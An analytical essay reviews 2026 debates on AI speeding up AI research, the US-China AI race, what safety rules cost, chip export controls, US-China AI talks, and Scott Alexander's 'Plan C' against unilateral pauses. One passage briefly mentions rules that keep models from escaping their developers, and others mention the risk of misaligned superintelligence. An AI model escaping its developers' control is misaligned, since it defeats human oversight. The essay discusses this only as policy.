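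Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. She thought Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, which is met when AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the fastest pace ever sustained without AI. Anthropic had said in a securities filing that week only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

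*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on a new model, had reached a different conclusion in October. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. AI has begun to take over some of the work, but people are still involved. That is much closer to what Alexander believed in 2023.

Both reports could be right, since AI may help Anthropic more than it helps Google. A doubling in speed also isn't a fast takeoff. It makes a six-month lead worth a year, which still looks more like the stealth bomber than the nuclear bomb. Alexander's comparison holds if the doubling happens only once, but not if each gain in speed brings the next one sooner. A single year of partly secret data from one company can't show which is happening. However, his original reason for doubt is now weaker, because Anthropic sped up by more than its extra compute can explain.

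### Who rules after a singularity?

If AI stays aligned through a takeoff, Alexander isn't sure that it would matter who controlled it, though most people would care a great deal. He does care how much power Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg have today. But he argues that Xi put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and nobody can revolt against the owner of a superintelligence. With enough star systems for everyone, people would also have little reason to fight over wealth. The ruler would only have to let them enjoy their utopias and enforce a few basic rules, for example by changing the laws of physics so that a punch passes through its target. Alexander admits that his argument depends heavily on the ruler being "not actively a sadist", a low bar that he thinks all three men would meet.

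But rulers also persecute people out of conviction. Chinese officials have tried to change the Uighurs' religion, language and loyalties, and a superintelligence would make that easier, even for rulers who didn't fear a revolt. Even a ruler who isn't a sadist may believe that other people should live as he thinks best. Dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and they eventually die. The owner of an aligned superintelligence might need nobody's help and might never die, so if he governed badly, there would be no way to remove him.

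Some of the decisions would be very large. Alexander mentions whether people may stimulate their own brains so intensely that they never want to stop, and when they may have children, given that some might want trillions. He is content to leave these decisions to China's National People's Congress, the US constitution or Meta's corporate charter. Leaving them to the Congress or to Meta comes close to leaving them to one man, because the Congress approves what the Communist Party's leaders put before it and Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta.

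The disagreement affects how much risk is worth taking to win. Alexander concludes that replacing one of these rulers with another is not worth a lower chance of survival. The reasoning behind the cutoff for a gamble on AI applies here too. If the worse ruler's future would be 99% as good as the better one's, hurrying to secure the better ruler is worth at most a 1% extra risk of extinction, even if hurrying is certain to work. If it would be only half as good, the limit is 50%. Alexander's conclusion therefore depends on the difference between rulers being small, and he gives little reason to believe this beyond the abundance of wealth.

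AI 2027 expresses more concern about this. It warns in its summary that a person or small group controlling aligned superintelligences could seize total power, and even in its happier ending, a small committee of officials and executives is in charge. An American who fears Xi controlling superintelligence would have to worry about that committee too.

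## Would slowing down mean losing to China or to less careful companies?

In 2023 Alexander doubted that there was a race. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, he accepted for the sake of argument that there was one and asked how far AI safety rules would set America back. He concluded that the effect is negligible, so small that nobody can be sure whether the rules would hurt or help.

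Alexander says America has ten times as much compute as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years in AI models. China is better at manufacturing and building infrastructure, so he thinks it hopes to win by applying AI. Under this strategy, which observers call "fast follow", China would spend about ten years catching up in chips. Until then, it would smuggle chips and steal techniques to stay within a year or two of the American models, and put its slightly weaker AI into factories, drones and robots.

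### What safety rules cost

The main American safety bills of 2025, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, covered only the largest developers. These companies would have to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help somebody hack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and tell the government about any that could. Alexander guesses that the tests would cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more it might spend to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. He allows another 1% for the next round of rules, which might include outside audits and tracking the location of chips. If training costs 2% more, America's tenfold advantage falls to about 9.8 times (10/1.02).

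If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, and each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, then losing 2% shortens the lead by only three to six days. Alexander also considers whether his estimate is ten times too low and there will be ten such rules. Ten rules that each added 10% would multiply training costs by 2.6 and reduce the advantage from tenfold to 3.9-fold, a loss of five to ten months. His argument therefore works for the rules he describes, but it doesn't show that safety rules in general would cause so little delay.

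By his figures, selling chips to China matters far more. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate. If America sold China its better chips, the ratio would fall to about 1.7. These ratios cover only one year's additions, so America's total advantage would shrink more slowly. Alexander points out that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also wanted to sell the chips. He doubts that a sober analysis of the race could lead anyone to both positions.

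America has since allowed some chip sales to China. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the best chip that China could buy under licence in November 2026 was the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that few orders had come in because China was trying to build its own chips, and that China was "probably many years behind". In the same week, the Commerce Department moved against a loophole through which Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Those data centres must now identify their users, and exporters need extra licences to sell chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

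The collapse Alexander feared does not seem to have happened, though partly because China didn't want the chips on offer. But a large advantage in chips has not produced a long lead in models. Eli Lifland, of the group behind AI 2027, thinks making superintelligence safe will require many years of slower progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he writes that America's lead over China is much shorter than that.

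### Does compliance cost more than it seems?

Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points but not with his conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, on his blog Strange Loop Canon, he argues that a company can't separate compliance from the rest of its work. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but he thinks it slows the business by much more than that. He also suspects that more compliance would not attract the brilliant young researchers whom AI companies want to hire.

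Krishnan doesn't measure how much the lawyers slow Facebook down, and he grants that they may prevent enough trouble to be worth it. One of his readers, who knew many AI researchers, disagreed about hiring. The reader wrote that most of these researchers wanted to build AI responsibly and that many had ended up at Anthropic.

Still, Krishnan has found a gap in Alexander's calculation. Alexander treats compliance as an added cost of each training run, but if it slows the whole company down, the loss grows every year. If America has a one-year lead and its companies progress 2% more slowly than China's, the lead lasts fifty years. At 20%, it lasts five. This assumes that China can keep up its pace without American work to copy. As long as China advances mainly by copying, slowing America also slows China.

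But Krishnan doubts that China will be content to follow. Alexander had written that the Chinese "don't really believe" in superintelligence, apart from a few people such as Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek. Krishnan calls this an "unstable parameter", because the Communist Party has often moved huge sums of money when it saw a strategic opportunity, and an American breakthrough might convince it that superintelligence is one.

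Alexander gives several reasons why safety rules might even help America. Rules that make companies keep their models from escaping or being stolen would also make spying harder for China. Chip tracking would expose smugglers. A small rule now might prevent a minor accident that would panic governments into passing much harsher ones. Krishnan replies that companies already guard their models closely because the models are worth billions of dollars, and he sees little sign that China's progress depends on stealing them.

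The two men disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Both favour restricting chip exports, and Alexander thinks some AI laws could help China. He criticises Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which requires paperwork from every school, hospital and small business that uses AI to make decisions. Krishnan fears safety laws will come to reach as widely, because regulation usually expands. Alexander is right that safety laws hardly matter to the race if they cover only a handful of giant developers, progress is gradual, and America keeps its advantage in compute. But if AI starts to improve itself quickly while China is close behind, every month might count, and it would matter a lot whether compliance costs 2% or 20%.

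### Alexander now wants America to win

Alexander ends the 2025 essay by saying that safety advocates "actually want to win the race with China", unlike executives who cite the race as a reason not to regulate them and then sell China their best technology. He writes that people who understand what superintelligence could do are reluctant to let dictators have it. In 2023 he had doubted that it would matter much whether Xi or an American was in charge after a singularity. He doesn't explain the change, and he doesn't say that winning would justify a lower chance of survival.

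In a footnote, Alexander predicts that China will be able to compete seriously on compute by about 2035 and will probably pull far ahead after that. He writes, "If America doesn't have superintelligence by then, we are in trouble." This is hard to reconcile with the ten or twenty years of slow progress he wanted in 2023. If America alone took that long, it would lose its lead, so China would have to slow down too.

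Alexander has always preferred a mutual pause. In spring 2026 he complained in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* that the debate had mostly stalled on the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral. But even a mutual pause would not affect both countries equally. America is building AI while China is still learning to make the chips, so a treaty that only stopped both from building AI would let China catch up. Alexander thinks a fair treaty would have to limit Chinese chip development, take effect only after China had finished it, or compensate America in some other way.

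### Is China racing for superintelligence?

The evidence Transformer collected in May 2026 mostly supports Alexander's view of China. The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national plan for AI, is about using AI throughout the economy. It doesn't mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as people. The Five-Year Plan that China released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than American companies. Zhipu, one of the best known, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

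Published plans are weak evidence, because a government could hide its real aims. Krishnan notes that what China says doesn't always match what it concentrates on. A national project to build superintelligence would be harder to hide, because it would need an enormous amount of compute in one place. The Chinese government has made no concerted effort to gather that compute. The shortage of orders for the H200 also suggests that China isn't racing to superintelligence, since a country desperate to get there first would probably buy every good chip it could, even while learning to make its own.

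American companies had reasons to claim otherwise. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

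But people who feared AI also spread the idea of a race. After ChatGPT appeared, some Biden administration officials came to believe that AGI was close and that the first country to reach it might dominate the world permanently. Several of the people behind the chip controls had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, and one of them had studied existential risk at Oxford. Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also its own main funder. This history partly confirms Alexander's suspicion in 2023 that Washington got its idea of a race from people who expected a singularity.

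The claim can also become true because people make it. A researcher at a Shanghai conference in 2025 heard a Chinese participant complain that the American government's new AI plan made life difficult for Chinese people arguing for safety rules. The plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance".

### What the two governments have agreed

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks called the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The two governments also promised to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, although it wasn't clear which incidents would count (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve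 America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release.

That summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it precisely. Neither country agreed to slow down, and Bessent said afterwards that American companies needed to keep their lead.

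The talks therefore weaken the claim that China will never discuss AI safety, but they fall far short of the pause that Alexander wants. Countries give up little by promising to keep humans in charge of weapons, and that promise is hard to check. They would give up a great deal if they agreed to stop training larger models, and each side would need a reliable way to check that the other had stopped.

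### Plan A and Plan C

If governments won't slow AI down, should companies do it themselves? In 2023, Alexander called a contest between careful and careless companies academic. In *Against SURA*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 31 October 2026, he argues that careful companies should try to be ahead, because a lead gives them time to look for an alignment method.

Alexander prefers what he calls Plan A, a global pause that would hopefully last for decades. If there is no such agreement, his fallback is Plan C, in which the companies that take alignment seriously build as large a joint lead as they can and then pause together until their nearest rival has almost caught up. If two of them were two months ahead, they could spend that time working on alignment before releasing a superintelligence they hoped was safe. Alexander wants them to pause as late as possible, so that they can do this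 research with AIs that are almost superintelligent. He admits the plan is dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world that keeps racing.

Alexander calls the opposing strategy "SURA", for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". He says its supporters think that careful companies must stop regardless of what their rivals do, that worried employees should quit even if they work on alignment, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if China does not. He objects that they are giving up Plan C for a tiny improvement, or none, in the chances of Plan A.

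Whether that is a bad trade depends on how likely each plan is to work. Suppose, for illustration, that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening, and that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with a pause and a 50% chance under Plan C without one. Raising the chance of a pause by one percentage point then adds 0.4 points to humanity's overall chance of survival, while lowering Plan C's chance of success by one point subtracts 0.9 points. Campaigners for a pause would have to be careful not to damage Plan C. But if Plan C had only a 1% chance of success, there would be almost nothing to damage, and working for a pause would be nearly all that mattered.

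Lifland gives a reason to think Plan C's chances are poor. He doesn't believe anybody is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research, and a lead of a few months would leave much less time than that. AI might do years of work in those months, but the companies would be relying on AIs they did not yet know how to align. The companies might also fail to stop. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic is an obvious candidate to carry out Plan C, wrote in late November that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

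### Does stopping alone achieve anything?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI almost daily, accepts that a global pause probably won't happen and that humanity may have to survive without one. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), he calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts the two plans conflict as much as Alexander thinks. He believes people who quit leading companies and explain why do raise awareness, and he expects moderate versions of SURA to improve even Plan C's chances on balance. He also thinks Alexander has put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because anyone who helps build something that might kill everyone needs a "damn good reason" to continue.

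Alexander's opponents can also defend a unilateral pause that is less absolute than SURA. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving suggests that one leading company should stop its research on more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume the research if nobody followed. Alexander prefers a deal in which companies promise to pause if their rivals do, which looks easier because no company has to go first. Irving disagrees, because a company that made such a promise would have to act on ambiguous signs of what its rivals were doing, and companies rarely act on that kind of evidence. He argues that a company could instead pause alone, on terms that suited its own teams.

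Irving's proposal avoids Alexander's main complaint, that SURA includes no plan for what to do if the race goes on. But it has a cost. A company that paused for three months without persuading anyone would have lost up to three months of its lead, and it would have spent them studying weaker AIs than the ones Alexander wants it to study. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, who sides with Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), thinks that careful companies need their lead because it pays for safety. If they lost it, he argues, they would have to take more risks to keep up. (An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored his post, though he says that his views are independent.)

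Lifland would apply much the same idea to the United States. He thinks the country should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Alexander's definition of SURA doesn't cover this unilateral pause, because it comes with a plan for what to do next.

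### Is Plan C just racing?

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum and a longtime admirer of Alexander, objects to Plan C on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that it amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalist race plans Alexander dislikes, because in both cases people decide they are the good side and hurry to build a dangerous technology before the bad side does. Alexander stresses the pause at the end, but Buterin points out that the companies would first have to race to build up a lead.

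Buterin holds Alexander to the argument of Alexander's old essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, which said that people should prefer honest debate to violence or propaganda because debate works better for those who are right, whereas a punch hurts just as much whoever throws it. Buterin thinks racing, like a punch, doesn't favor those who are right. If every developer that trusted its own intentions followed Plan C, they would all speed up.

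In a Twitter reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander repeated that he would most like governments to agree on a pause or, failing that, the careful companies to agree on one. If both attempts fail, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to lay down its arms because war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He also votes for the Democrats as the lesser evil, although he thinks American party politics is vicious.

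Unlike the better side in these examples, a careful AI company could itself cause the disaster that everybody fears most. It could finish first and still kill everyone, including the people it meant to protect, whereas a Ukrainian victory would not destroy Ukraine. The company would be making the bet that Alexander warned against in *Kelly Bets*, but with better intentions. Ben Pace includes this danger in a comparison. Mexican drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens decides to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, having stopped the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

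Pace's example is unfair to Alexander in a different way, because it includes a government strong enough to stop both groups, and Alexander proposes Plan C for a world where nobody can. In that world, the case for helping a careful company depends on how much safer its AI would be than its rivals' and on how much its efforts speed up everyone else. Alexander's analogy with Ukraine is reasonable if a few months of extra alignment work would make a likely catastrophe unlikely, but if that work would barely change the odds, the careful company is mostly adding another competitor to the race.
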